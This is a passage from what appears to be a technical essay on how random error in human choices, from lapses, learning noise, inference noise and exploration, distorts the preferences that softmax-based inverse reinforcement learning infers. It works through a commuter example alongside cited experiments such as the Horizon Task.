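p(route) ∝ exp( R(route) ) / Σ s(route, other), summing over all routes including itself

Here R is the reward of a route and s measures how similar two routes are. The similarity is highest for routes with identical features and falls along a bell curve as the features move apart:

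s = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where d is the distance between the features of the two routes and σ, the bandwidth, sets how far apart two routes can be and still count as similar. (A constant factor cancels out.) The idea comes from an economic model in which a person first picks an attribute and then picks one of the options that have it. Three identical routes form a crowd of three, so each gets a third of its usual weight and together they count as one. If no two routes are at all similar, every crowd has size one and the formula reduces to the softmax rule.

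For this trial the researchers set the crowd size to one on the left and three on the right. LESS then predicts that 47.5 per cent will go left, as before. In a chi-square test, the observed choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (0.72, p = 0.4). The bandwidth could account for the remaining gap. If the three right-hand routes were one bandwidth apart, each would have a crowd size of 1 + 2 × 0.61 ≈ 2.21, and LESS would predict that 40 per cent go left.

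The evidence is weaker than the test suggests, because the test treats the 47.5 per cent as exact although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance, and 0.6 from the LESS prediction. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted. They were choosing between a few complete routes drawn on a screen, so they may have decided between left and right before picking a route, which would produce much the same result even if they ignored how many routes were on each side.

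Still, the result is direct evidence about the bonus of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 that maximum causal entropy gives the old town for having three streets. Adding the two routes should have raised the log-odds of going right by 1.10, but they rose by 0.28, with a standard error of 0.46. In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's terms, that corresponds to a κ of about 0.74, where 0 is the full bonus and 1 is none. An observer who assumed the full bonus would conclude from the experimental trial that people prefer the left-hand route to a typical right-hand one by 0.72, whereas the control trial shows a slight preference for the right, of 0.10.

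### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

Three of Bobu and colleagues' 80 participants failed the attention test. Someone who hasn't read the instructions is as likely to go through the obstacle when it stands for a cliff as when it stands for a puddle. Psychologists call such errors lapses. Under the softmax rule, errors become extremely rare as their consequences get worse, but lapses stop the error rate from falling below a certain level.

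Suppose the commuter follows the softmax rule at temperature 1, except that on 4 per cent of mornings she is distracted and picks one of two roads at random. An observer who knows the temperature but ignores lapses will infer the following differences.

| True difference in value | Share taking the worse road | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 2.66 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 3.61 |
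| 10 | 2.0% | 3.89 |

The observer infers small differences almost correctly, but can never infer one above 3.89, however much she would hate the worse road. Lapses distort the results even more when someone estimates the temperature from her choices. Suppose half of her choices have a true difference of 1 and half a difference of 10, and an experimenter who knows both values fits a single temperature. The softmax rule makes errors at a difference of 10 so improbable that a few of them dominate the fit, and the estimate comes out at about 2.1 instead of 1. The fitted model then predicts that she will take the better road on 61 per cent of the mornings when the difference is 1, when she actually takes it on 72 per cent.

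Probability matching is another way of choosing that can ignore the stakes. In the textbook case, one of two lights comes on 70 per cent of the time, and a person guesses that light on 70 per cent of trials. They are right 58 per cent of the time, but would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always guessed the more common light. If each correct guess wins one prize, guessing the more common light is worth 0.7 prizes on average and guessing the other is worth 0.3, a difference of 0.4. An observer who applies the model to this person's guesses with a temperature of 1 would infer a difference of 0.85. The observer would need to use a temperature of 0.47 to infer the true difference.

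However, no single temperature fits a strict matcher when the size of the prize changes. If the prize becomes ten times as large, the softmax rule predicts almost no wrong guesses, while the matcher still guesses 70/30. Matching also depends on ratios, whereas softmax depends on differences. Someone who chose between lotteries in proportion to their chances of winning would split two to one between chances of 2 and 1 per cent, and nine to eight between chances of 90 and 80 per cent. The observer would infer differences of 0.69 and 0.12, when the true ones are 0.01 and 0.10 of a prize, and so would get wrong which difference is larger.

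### Temperatures that shift

Zhu and colleagues looked for features of a game that went with noisier play. People played more noisily when their own largest possible payoff was higher, when their payoffs varied more, and when an action was better in some circumstances and worse in others. For example, suppose two circumstances are equally likely. An action that pays 10 in the first and 1 in the second beats one that pays 1 and 9 by 0.5 on average. An action that pays 6 and 5 beats one that pays 5.5 and 4.5 by the same average amount, but it is better in both circumstances. The first comparison is harder, although the softmax rule gives the same odds for both. Participants took longer over the games that the researchers classed as complex and, in the follow-up experiment, were less sure of their choices in those games.

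These features explained about a third of the variation in the fitted noise. One of the strongest was the gap between the player's largest possible payoff and the opponent's. The model has no term for fairness, so some of the fitted noise may be concern for the other player.

If temperature rises with the range of rewards, an observer who assumes it is fixed will misjudge how much the commuter values money. Suppose she picks the cheaper of two roads 70 per cent of the time, both when the tolls are 1 and 2 euros and when they are 10 and 20. At a fixed temperature of 1, the observer infers a reward difference of 0.85 between the roads in both cases. The tolls differ by 1 euro in the first case and 10 in the second, so a euro seems to matter ten times as much to her when the tolls are low.

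Participants in Jepma and colleagues' experiment also chose the worse-looking option less often as a block of 20 trials went on, even after allowing for the size of the gap between the options. All four models the researchers tried of how people learn the payouts fitted both age groups better when the temperature could change during the block. Suppose a commuter takes the better of two roads on 60 per cent of mornings in her first week and 90 per cent in her tenth. If the temperature is held fixed, her preference would appear to have risen from 0.41 to 2.20, even if the roads had not changed. Jepma and colleagues caution that a fitted temperature also reflects whatever else a model gets wrong, so a falling temperature may only mean that their learning models describe later choices better.

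They give the same caution about differences between people. The adolescents, aged 12 to 15, chose the worse-looking option more often than the adults and responded less to the size of the gap between the options. If an adult takes the better of two options 85 per cent of the time and an adolescent 70 per cent, an observer who gives them the same temperature will infer differences in value of 1.73 and 0.85. The adolescent would seem to care half as much about the points, but might only be choosing more noisily.

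Pooling people creates another problem, because a mixture of different softmax curves is not a softmax curve. *Homogeneity Bias* points out that most experimenters estimate one parameter from a whole pool of subjects who are likely to differ. Suppose half of a group has a temperature of 0.5 and the other half a temperature of 5. For a difference of 1, the group takes the better option 72 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.1. For a difference of 5, it takes the better option 87 per cent of the time, which corresponds to 2.7. The group's apparent temperature rises with the stakes even though each person's temperature stays the same. This could explain some of the trouble researchers have had in carrying a temperature from one game to another.

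### What each repair assumes

Economists usually deal with similar options by using the nested logit model, which sorts them into groups. As Pitis sets it out, the softmax rule applies within each group, and a second softmax rule chooses between the groups on the basis of their soft values. If τ₁ is the temperature within groups, τ₂ the temperature between them and V(group) the soft value of a group at temperature τ₁, then

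P(group) ∝ exp( V(group)/τ₂ )

A group of three equally good routes gets a bonus of (τ₁/τ₂) ln 3 in the log-odds. When the temperatures are equal, the bonus is ln 3, as in maximum causal entropy. Bobu and colleagues' result corresponds to a ratio of about 0.26. The observer has to know which options belong together before fitting anything. Two colours of bus are easy to group, but a route that follows the motorway for its first half and goes through the old town for its second doesn't clearly belong to either group.

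LESS avoids fixed groups but needs a measure of similarity that matches the one people use. If the observer records only length and tolls, routes on opposite sides of a river may look identical. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed LESS and grouped routes partly by their position, which the observer didn't know about. Assuming LESS still gave more accurate inferences than assuming the Boltzmann model. They acknowledge that the Boltzmann model could do better in the worst case, where the missing feature makes every option distinct to the person. In other simulations, the observer did better by assuming whichever of the two models had generated the demonstrations, so similarity weighting makes inferences worse when people don't group their options.

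Choosing the measure can be difficult in practice. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) study AI systems that pick from a list of options. They subtract from each option's score the logarithm of its crowd size, which reflects how many similar options are in the list. For a group of identical options, this is the correction that Fudenberg and Strzalecki's formula makes at κ = 1. The correction raised one system's accuracy from 57 to 74 per cent when the list contained five paraphrases of a wrong answer. But another system's raw similarity scores averaged 0.98 for paraphrases and 0.80 for different options, so applying the correction to those scores would also have penalised options that weren't copies.

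A lapse term is simpler. With probability ε the person picks at random from the n options, and otherwise follows the softmax rule:

P(a) = (1 − ε) softmax(a) + ε/n

The observer must assume that lapses are equally common whatever the stakes and fall evenly on all the options. A tired driver who goes straight on by default violates the second assumption. The observer also needs some choices with an obvious answer, like the route through the obstacle, because if every choice has a true difference of 1, a temperature of 1 with 4 per cent lapses predicts the same split as a temperature of 1.05 with none. With lapses added, the model also no longer satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who lapses on 10 per cent of choices and otherwise always takes the best option takes it 19 times as often as the runner-up when there are two options, and 28 times as often when there are three.

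Letting the temperature vary is the most demanding repair. Zhu and colleagues could estimate it for each game because they had set the payoffs themselves and had more than 90,000 choices. An observer of the commuter is trying to find the payoffs, but can infer only their ratio to the temperature from her choices. If the temperature can differ freely between junctions, a 60/40 split at one and a 90/10 split at another may reflect the same difference in value, with a temperature 5.4 times as high at the first. To exclude that possibility, the observer needs a rule from another source for how temperature depends on recorded features, such as the number of lanes or the time of day.

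## Does the randomness arise in choosing or in learning what things are worth?

Similarity weights, lapse terms and shifting temperatures all keep the softmax rule's assumption that randomness arises at the moment of choice. Under that assumption, the commuter knows what each road is worth to her but chooses imprecisely. But she could also take the worse road because she has misjudged it. In that case her rating is wrong, and she picks the road she rates highest without any randomness.

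Theories of learning have mostly ignored this possibility. *Fidelity of the representation of value in decision-making* points out that the classical models assume people store values without error, so poor decisions must have another source, such as unpredictable rewards or a softmax rule. Most of the direct evidence against that assumption comes from Valentin Wyart, a neuroscientist in Paris, and various collaborators.

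### Errors that come in runs

In a standard learning model, the commuter finishes a trip and moves her estimate of the road part of the way towards what she has just experienced. If the estimate was V and the trip turned out to be worth r, then

V ← V + α (r − V) + ε

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far she moves her estimate, and r − V is her surprise. The last term, ε, which standard models leave out, is learning noise, a random error in updating what an option is worth. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) fitted a version to people's choices in which the standard deviation of the noise is a fixed fraction ζ of the size of the update. Suppose she rates the motorway at 50 points, has a trip worth 70, and moves her estimate halfway towards 70. Without noise, her new estimate is 60. If ζ is 0.5, the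 noise has a standard deviation of 5, so about two times in three her new estimate is between 55 and 65. Her next update starts from that noisy estimate.

Randomness in choosing arises anew with each choice, whereas an error in a stored value lasts until later experience corrects it. Suppose two commuters each take the worse of two roads on 16 per cent of mornings. Anna knows exactly what the roads are worth but chooses noisily, so after an error her chance of another the next morning is still 16 per cent. Beth always takes the road she rates higher, but the difference between her two estimates is normally distributed around its true value, and four fifths of any deviation carries over to the next day. After an error, her chance of another the next morning is about 62 per cent. Beth's runs of errors last 2.6 mornings on average, compared with 1.2 for Anna.

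The maximum causal entropy model matches averages, and Anna and Beth have the same averages, so the observer infers a difference of 1.66 for both. Beth's figure is much less certain than it looks, because 100 of her mornings give only about as precise an estimate of her error rate as 18 independent mornings would. A short record can even reverse the sign of the inferred difference. Anna takes the worse road five mornings running in about 0.01 per cent of weeks, but Beth does so in more than 2 per cent, and an observer who recorded only one of those weeks would conclude that she prefers that road.

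### The drifting game

Findling, Dromnelle and colleagues (2018), in *Noisy inference of value signals in frontal cortex drives exploration*, set out to measure how much of people's apparent randomness is like Beth's. They had 29 people choose repeatedly between two options that paid between 1 and 99 points. The average payout of each option drifted over time, so players had to keep learning the values. In four of the eight blocks, players saw only the payout of their chosen option. In the remaining four, they also saw what the other option would have paid.

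In their full 2019 paper, Findling and colleagues counted 15.7 per cent of choices as non-greedy, meaning that a fitted learning model rated the chosen option below the other one. Researchers had usually attributed such choices to curiosity or to noise in choosing. Findling and colleagues instead fitted a model with both learning noise and a softmax rule. An analyst can separate the two because, in simulations with the same share of non-greedy choices, learning noise made each choice depend more on the ones before it.

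The model with learning noise fitted people's choices better than the model without it, in both kinds of block. The researchers then used each person's choices to infer the likely path of that person's noisy estimates. The noise in those estimates could by itself explain 60.6 per cent of non-greedy choices when players saw only their own payout, and 86.1 per cent when they saw both payouts.

The blocks that showed both payouts are a better test of maximum causal entropy, which assumes a person has nothing to find out. A player who sees both payouts has no reason to try an option just to learn about it. In those blocks, a rule that always takes the higher-rated option described people better than the softmax rule did. Noise in choosing was also smaller than in the other blocks, while learning noise showed no significant change (p = 0.24). A study of 29 people could have missed a modest change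 in learning noise, but the contrast suggests that people can reduce their randomness in choosing when it serves no purpose, but not their errors in learning.

The apparent learning noise may just be regular behaviour that the learning model leaves out, such as a consistent overreaction to the latest payout. To check this, the researchers had 30 more people play the same blocks twice, always seeing both payouts. Regular behaviour would push a player towards the same choices both times, while random errors would make the two runs differ. The researchers simulated each player with different proportions of systematic and random noise, and the simulations best matched the observed consistency when 31.8 per cent of the noise was systematic. That leaves about 68 per cent as unpredictable variation, so regular behaviour missing from the model can't explain all the noise. However, the test covers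 only the blocks with both payouts, and it can't distinguish random error from a change of strategy between the two runs.

Brain scans of the original 29 players gave some independent support for the distinction between the two kinds of noise. When a payout appeared, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the estimated learning noise. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, accompanied more exploratory choices, but only in the blocks where players saw a single payout. The scans can't confirm the percentages, because the noise estimates came from the fitted model, but they do make it less likely that the distinction exists only in the model.

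### Volatility moves the two in opposite directions

Lee and colleagues found that learning noise and randomness in choosing don't rise and fall together, so an observer has less reason to use one temperature for both. They recruited 200 people online, kept the 154 who did better than chance in every condition, and repeated the study with another 142. Everyone played three versions of a two-option game. In the reference version, each option's average payout stayed fixed for a short round. In another, the averages also stayed fixed, but individual payouts were a less reliable guide to them. In the volatile version, the averages drifted, and the better option sometimes became the worse one.

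People had a higher choice temperature and lower learning noise in the volatile version than in either stable version. No fitted quantity differed significantly between the two stable versions. The two changes also looked independent, with a correlation of −0.03 across people between the fall in learning noise and the rise in temperature. An observer who fitted only a single temperature would see just the net effect of these opposing changes, and could not tell it from a change in how much the person cared.

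The shifts make sense as ways to limit lost reward. Lee and colleagues simulated players and found that a given amount of learning noise reduces reward more when values keep changing, while a given choice temperature reduces it less. They estimated that in both of the harder versions, learning noise reduced the advantage people could have gained over the option they passed up by about 12 per cent, and randomness in choosing reduced it by about 4 per cent.

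Steady behaviour can come from noisy learning as well as from firm preferences. In the same data, people with a higher choice temperature switched between the options far more often (a correlation of 0.71), while people with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14). Both groups chose the better option less often. A commuter who stays on the same road for weeks may have a strong preference, or she may have misjudged the other road and not yet had the experience that would correct her.

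### The size of the misreading

Take the 15.7 per cent of non-greedy choices and suppose that an observer treats them all as softmax errors. At temperature 1, the inferred difference in value is

ln(0.843 / 0.157) ≈ 1.7

If learning noise explains 60.6 per cent of those choices, only 39.4 per cent of them arose in choosing. That is 6.2 per cent of all choices, and the difference becomes

ln(0.938 / 0.062) ≈ 2.7

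The observer who ignores learning noise underestimates by about 1 how much better the person thinks the preferred option is, which is more than a third of the corrected figure. This calculation is only illustrative, and it treats all trials alike although the gap between the options drifted throughout the game. A proper correction would have to follow the estimates trial by trial, as Findling and colleagues did.

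The softmax reading has a deeper problem when players see both payouts. Suppose a person always takes the option she rates higher, and her learning noise is proportional to the size of her updates, as in Lee and colleagues' equation. If every payout and her starting values were ten times as large, her estimates, surprises and errors would be too, and she would make exactly the same choices. As with the probability matcher, no single temperature fits her choices at both sizes of payout.

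Adding the person's current estimates to the state would fix the model in principle. But an observer can't work out a commuter's estimates without already knowing what each past trip was worth to her.

### Does practice remove the problem?

A defender of the model can reply that these players were beginners, or at least people whose knowledge kept going out of date, whereas engineers usually collect demonstrations from people who already know the task. A driver with ten years on the same roads is rarely surprised and hardly changes her estimates when she is. If her learning rate is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the 20-point surprise in the earlier example leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, compared with 5 for the beginner. This is a good reply for a stable task, and the 60.6 per cent figure should not be applied to such a driver.

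However, a person can also make random errors in working out what situation she is in. An experienced commuter may know exactly how bad a traffic jam is for her and still have to judge, from a radio report, a warning sign and the look of the slip road, whether there is one this morning. Random error in combining such evidence is called inference noise. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues found a lot of it in a task where nobody had to learn what anything was worth.

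The participants watched between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and then said which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each deck favoured a certain tilt, and a coloured ring showed throughout which tilt went with which deck. A single pattern gave only weak evidence. The best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the patterns and name the deck with the highest total.

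By varying the number of patterns, the researchers could find where the noise entered. Suppose that four patterns favour the right deck by 1 unit and sixteen favour it by 4. If noise enters only at the moment of choice, with a standard deviation of 1, errors fall from 16 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. If each pattern adds its own noise, the standard deviation doubles when the number of patterns quadruples, and errors fall only to 2.3 per cent.

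The variability of people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of patterns, so noise at the moment of choice could not be the main cause. Blurred vision would also add noise with every pattern, so in a second experiment people sometimes judged the last pattern alone. They could reliably tell tilts apart at about 2.4 degrees, but eyesight could explain their other errors only if that threshold were 21 degrees. After allowing for noise in vision, inference and response selection together, Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 89 per cent of the excess variability to inference in one experiment and 96 per cent in the other. Response selection accounted for about 5 and 3 per cent.

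A third experiment secretly repeated the sequences. Stable biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest patterns, explained 33 per cent of the departures from ideal choice with two decks and 37 per cent with three. About two thirds of the departures were again unpredictable, which is close to the split that Findling and colleagues found for learning.

These results limit the reply about practice, though less than one might conclude from the percentages. Accuracy did not improve between the first and second halves of the experiment, so inference noise isn't just a beginner's confusion about the rules. But participants had at most two sessions of about an hour, and Drugowitsch and colleagues leave open whether days or weeks of training would make people more precise. The patterns were also fast and deliberately ambiguous. A commuter who drives to work on an empty road on a clear morning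 has little evidence to combine, and the experiment gives no reason to expect much inference noise from her.

Inference noise also produces a different pattern of errors from learning noise. Each sequence began afresh, and people's previous choices had no detectable effect on their next ones, so their errors, unlike Beth's, didn't carry over from one decision to the next. These errors would look much like softmax errors to an observer who counts choice frequencies. But their size depends on how much evidence a decision calls for, so a temperature estimated from simple decisions will be wrong for complicated ones.

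### Cognitive noise as researchers now see it

Choices between gambles are a harder test of the reply, because the experimenter can show all the odds and prizes on the screen and leave nothing to learn or perceive. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies. When two gambles have similar expected values, people who see the same pair again reverse their choice about 25 per cent of the time. In one study, choices were still substantially inconsistent between the eleventh and twelfth repetitions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity removes the inconsistency.

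Pressing the wrong button doesn't explain all of people's inconsistency either. Sanborn and colleagues compare a gamble offering a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10 with one in which the two chances are swapped. The first gamble is better by any measure, and people choosing between pairs like this were inconsistent only 2.4 per cent of the time in one study and 5.5 per cent in another. Button-pressing mistakes would be equally common in easy and hard choices, so the extra inconsistency in hard choices must come from working out what the gambles are worth. Sanborn and colleagues conclude that most noise in both perception and preference arises in such computations.

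They also find that noise is far from independent over time. When people try to tap a key every three seconds for a thousand taps, their intervals drift, and an error on one tap is related to errors many taps later. Most of this evidence concerns estimates and response times, and it may not apply to choices between two options. If it does, even a fully practised demonstrator would violate the assumption that the randomness in her choices is independent from one step to the next.

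Researchers disagree about whether the noise is a defect. Sanborn and colleagues suspect that the mind handles uncertainty by drawing samples of possible answers, each close to the last, which would make the randomness useful. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) report that moderate noise inside artificial neural networks helps them cope with uncertain conditions. The unpredictable part of the variability seems to be large across quite different tasks. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) put it at up to 86 per cent in games that reward exploring.

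Economists have also taken up the idea. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) ask people which of two sequences of numbers has the larger sum. The answer doesn't depend on taste, so any inconsistency must come from how people make the comparison. In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) argue that limited cognitive resources force the brain to represent information imprecisely, and that the brain takes this imprecision into account, which leads to both random choices and systematic biases.

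The biases matter to an observer because a longer record doesn't average them away. Suppose the commuter's two roads are both better than a typical road by 2. She has a precise sense of the one she drives every day, but her impression of the other is so vague that her best guess lies halfway between that impression and a typical road. On average, she therefore rates the other road at only 1. An observer who assumes temperature 1 and applies the softmax rule to those ratings will infer that she values the familiar road more by 1, though the two are equally good for her. Ten years of commuting haven't corrected this because she has always taken the same road.

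## What if a person picks a worse option in order to learn?

A commuter who has always driven the same road has only a vague impression of the other one, and she can correct it only by driving that road, even though she currently rates it lower. Psychologists call this exploration, as opposed to exploiting the option that looks best. An observer who sees only which road she takes will read the trip as a mistake or as a sign that she likes the other road.

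### Information has no value in the model

Suppose she knows that the old road is worth 50 points a trip. A new road has opened, and she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 30 or 60, so it is worth 45 on average. She can find out which by taking it once. If she has only one trip left, she should take the old road. If she has six trips left, staying on the old road earns 300 points. Trying the new road first earns 45 on average, and she can then take the better road for the other five trips. The better road is equally likely to be worth 50 or 60, so those trips earn an average of 55 each, and the expected total is 45 + 5 × 55 = 320.

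The maximum causal entropy model has no room for this reason, because it assumes that she already knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. Whichever road she takes, she arrives at the same office with the same trips ahead of her, so the soft value of what follows cancels:

Q(new) − Q(old) = r(new) + V(next) − r(old) − V(next) = r(new) − r(old)

The number of remaining trips doesn't affect the prediction, so the model predicts the same split with six trips left as with one. Adding her beliefs to the state would give the information a value, but, as with learning noise, the observer can't see those beliefs.

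Engineers use the entropy bonus to make artificial learners explore. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, and a bonus for varied behaviour keeps it trying the alternatives. That is a good reason to train machines with the bonus, but it isn't evidence that people vary their choices for the same reason. The bonus also doesn't match curiosity, because it depends only on the probabilities of the actions. An even split between two roads gets a bonus of 0.69 whether a driver has taken them a thousand times or never, and whether this is her first trip or her last.

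Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the Boltzmann-rational model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They treat it as a description of someone who can't reliably pick the best option, not as a model of learning or exploration. They add that it could describe exploration if the temperature fell towards zero over time.

### The Horizon Task

In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, an experiment that separates exploring from ordinary error. Players choose between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's average stays fixed during a game, and its payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, so the player has seen either two payouts from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player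 then has either one free choice or six.

The researchers analyse only the first free choice, when players in long and short games have the same information and differ only in how many choices they have left. Later choices are harder to interpret, because people play the better-paying machine more and so know more about it.

Wilson and colleagues found two changes when six choices remained instead of one. Players chose the less familiar machine more often, which is directed exploration. Their choices also depended less on what the machines had paid, which is random exploration. Of 30 players, 25 showed the first change and 28 the second. With six choices left, players were equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one had paid 8 points less on average. An observer who applied the softmax rule to that even split would infer that the players valued the machines equally,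 even though they had good reason to think one paid 8 points more.

Some of this exploring is sensible and some is excessive. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) report in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* that the best strategy is to treat the less familiar machine as worth 3 extra points when six choices remain and no extra points when only one does, without any randomness. People often add more than 3 points, and their choices also show some randomness.

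### The same choice twice

Players' more variable choices in long games may not be random. A player might be following a rule missing from the researchers' model, such as favouring whichever machine paid most recently. Wang and Wilson tested this by giving players every game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. They recruited 80 students and excluded 15 whose accuracy was not clearly better than chance, although including them did not change the main results. The remaining 65 students each played an average of about 65 pairs of repeated games.

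The basic findings held up. With six choices left, players took the lower-paying machine more often when they knew both equally well, and took the less familiar machine more often when they knew one better than the other.

The repeated games then show how much of the variation comes from what was on the screen. Suppose that a player takes the lower-paying machine on 20 per cent of the occasions when she faces a certain kind of choice. If the screen fully determines what she does, she will do the same thing both times, and none of her pairs will be inconsistent. If she chooses afresh each time, the probability that her two choices differ is

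0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

or 2p(1 − p) in general, where p is the probability of taking the lower-paying machine.

Wang and Wilson calculated p separately for each difference in payouts and each information condition before averaging. This matters because some choices are easier than others. If p is 0.05 in half of the games and 0.35 in the other half, the expected inconsistency is 0.275, but using the average p of 0.2 would give 0.32. A researcher who used the overall average would find the players surprisingly consistent and attribute this to a hidden rule, when the players were only responding to the payouts.

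The observed inconsistency fell between the two extremes in both information conditions and at both game lengths. It was also higher in the long games, so at least part of the extra variability in those games was not caused by what was on the screen.

To measure the shares, Wang and Wilson fitted a choice equation:

ΔQ = ΔR + A ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

The player takes the right-hand machine if ΔQ is positive. ΔR is how many more points that machine has given on average than the left-hand one. ΔI is +1 if the right-hand machine is less familiar, −1 if the left-hand one is, and 0 if the player knows both equally well. A is the information bonus, in points, and b is a preference for one side. The noise consists of n_det, which is the same in both copies of a game, and n_ran, which changes between them.

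By this estimate the repeatable part accounts for about 14 per cent of the noise variance, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 29. Wang and Wilson treat the remaining 86 per cent as an upper limit on true randomness. Anything that differed between the two encounters counts as random here, including where the player was looking, whether she was fidgeting and what she remembered of earlier games. In simulations, the fitting method also underestimated the standard deviation of the repeatable part by about a third. Correcting for that would raise its share of the variance to roughly 26 per cent, and most of the variation would still be unexplained by anything on the screen.

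The two kinds of noise grew in similar proportion when more choices remained. Wang and Wilson point out that shrinking the weight on ΔR would have the same effect, since only the size of the noise relative to the payouts affects the choice. On that reading, players with time to recover from a bad choice give less weight to immediate payouts.

Choices alone don't show which change occurred. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) show that a weaker response to reward, more noise and a readiness to decide on less evidence can all produce the same choice curve. They used response times from 46 players to separate the third explanation from the other two, and found that deciding on less evidence explained little of the change.

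### A liking for new roads

The same equation shows what an observer would infer about the commuter. Leave out the side preference and let s be the scale of the noise in points, which plays the part of the temperature. The probability that she takes the new road is then

P(new) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(ΔR + A ΔI)/s ))

Suppose the old road has averaged 60 points over three trips and the new road was worth 56 on its only trip, so ΔR = −4 and ΔI = 1. Let s be 5. If this is her last trip, information is useless, so the information bonus A is 0 and she takes the new road with probability 0.31. If she has six trips left and A is 8, the probability is 0.69.

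An observer who knows that s is 5 and watches people with six trips left will infer that they value the new road at 4 points more, although they expect it to be worth 4 points less. If the observer's features include both the payouts and whether a road is new, the model will fit the behaviour by giving newness a weight of 8 points. It will then predict that 69 per cent of people will take the new road on their last trip, although only 31 per cent will. If the record contains equal numbers of choices made with six trips left and on the last trip, the overall split will be even and the observer will infer that people are indifferent, although they favour the new road with six trips left and disfavour it on the last.

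A real taste for novelty would produce the same 69 per cent, but it wouldn't disappear on the last trip. An observer who knows how many trips each person has left can therefore distinguish it from a wish to learn. Most records of behaviour don't include that number.

Random exploration also distorts the inference because the more she experiments while she has time to learn, the closer to indifferent she appears. Suppose she has driven both roads twice and one has averaged 8 points more. With one trip left and s = 4, she takes the better road 88 per cent of the time. With six trips left and s = 8, she takes it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that s is always 4 will infer a difference of 8 points in the first case and 4 in the second. If s rose to 16, she would take the better road 62 per cent of the time and the observer would infer a difference of 2 points.

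### How uncertainty shapes choice

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly how many choices they have left, but they may have some idea of how little they know about each option. The psychologist Samuel Gershman and his collaborators have studied how this uncertainty affects choice, using slot machines labelled "safe" or "risky". A safe machine pays the same amount every time in a game, so one play reveals its value. A risky machine's payouts vary around an average, so its value takes more plays to learn.

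The labels let the researchers vary relative and total uncertainty separately. Pairing a risky machine with a safe one makes one option more uncertain than the other, which is relative uncertainty. Pairing two risky machines instead of two safe ones raises total uncertainty but keeps the two options equally uncertain.

Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, tested 116 people in 30 games of ten choices. Relative uncertainty moved people towards the risky machine whatever the difference in expected payouts. Total uncertainty left the balance between the machines alone but made choices less sensitive to that difference. The equation for this pattern, as Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) give it in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, is

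P(first option) = Φ( w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU )

V is the difference in expected payouts, RU is the difference between the standard deviations of the person's two estimates, and TU is their total uncertainty. Φ turns the sum into a probability using the bell curve. If w₂ and w₃ are zero, only V matters, as in a softmax rule with a fixed temperature.

In Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's data, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.245 for value alone, 0.317 with relative uncertainty added and 0.332 with total uncertainty added as well. Relative uncertainty therefore accounted for most of the improvement. The evidence on total uncertainty is harder to interpret, because people may also learn less well when both machines are risky, which would make their choices look noisier. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras argue from the full equation's better fit that poorer learning isn't the whole explanation.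 When Tomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 people in a brain scanner, the pull towards the risky machine was clear, but the loss of sensitivity fell short of significance (p = 0.07).

Tomov and colleagues estimated w₁ = 0.166 and w₂ = 0.175, so an extra point of standard deviation moved choices about as much as an extra point of expected payout. If two options have the same expected payout but the standard deviation of one estimate is 4 points higher, the equation predicts that people will choose the less certain option 76 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, an observer would infer a preference of 1.14 for that option. Once people have tried both options enough that they are equally uncertain about them, the predicted split returns to 50/50 and the inferred preference disappears.

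Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras use "random exploration" only for randomness that changes with total uncertainty. A person whose choices are equally erratic however much she knows has a high softmax temperature, but she isn't exploring in this sense.

### People explore differently

The information bonus varies too much between people for an observer to estimate a typical value and subtract it from everyone's choices. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* (Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a long reward-learning task, some of the 56 participants sought uncertain options and others avoided them. These tendencies were stable across testing days, but they can cancel out in a group average. If the typical bonus is 4 points but one commuter's is −4 because she avoids uncertainty, subtracting the typical bonus doubles the error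 in her inferred preference from 4 points to 8.

Some of the differences are related to age and anxiety. Phelps and colleagues compared 141 younger and 157 older adults in the Horizon Task. The older group had a smaller information bonus in both short and long games, and chose less randomly in the long ones. An observer who assumed a single temperature would conclude from the long games that older people care more about points. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, studied 985 people and found less directed exploration among those prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety.

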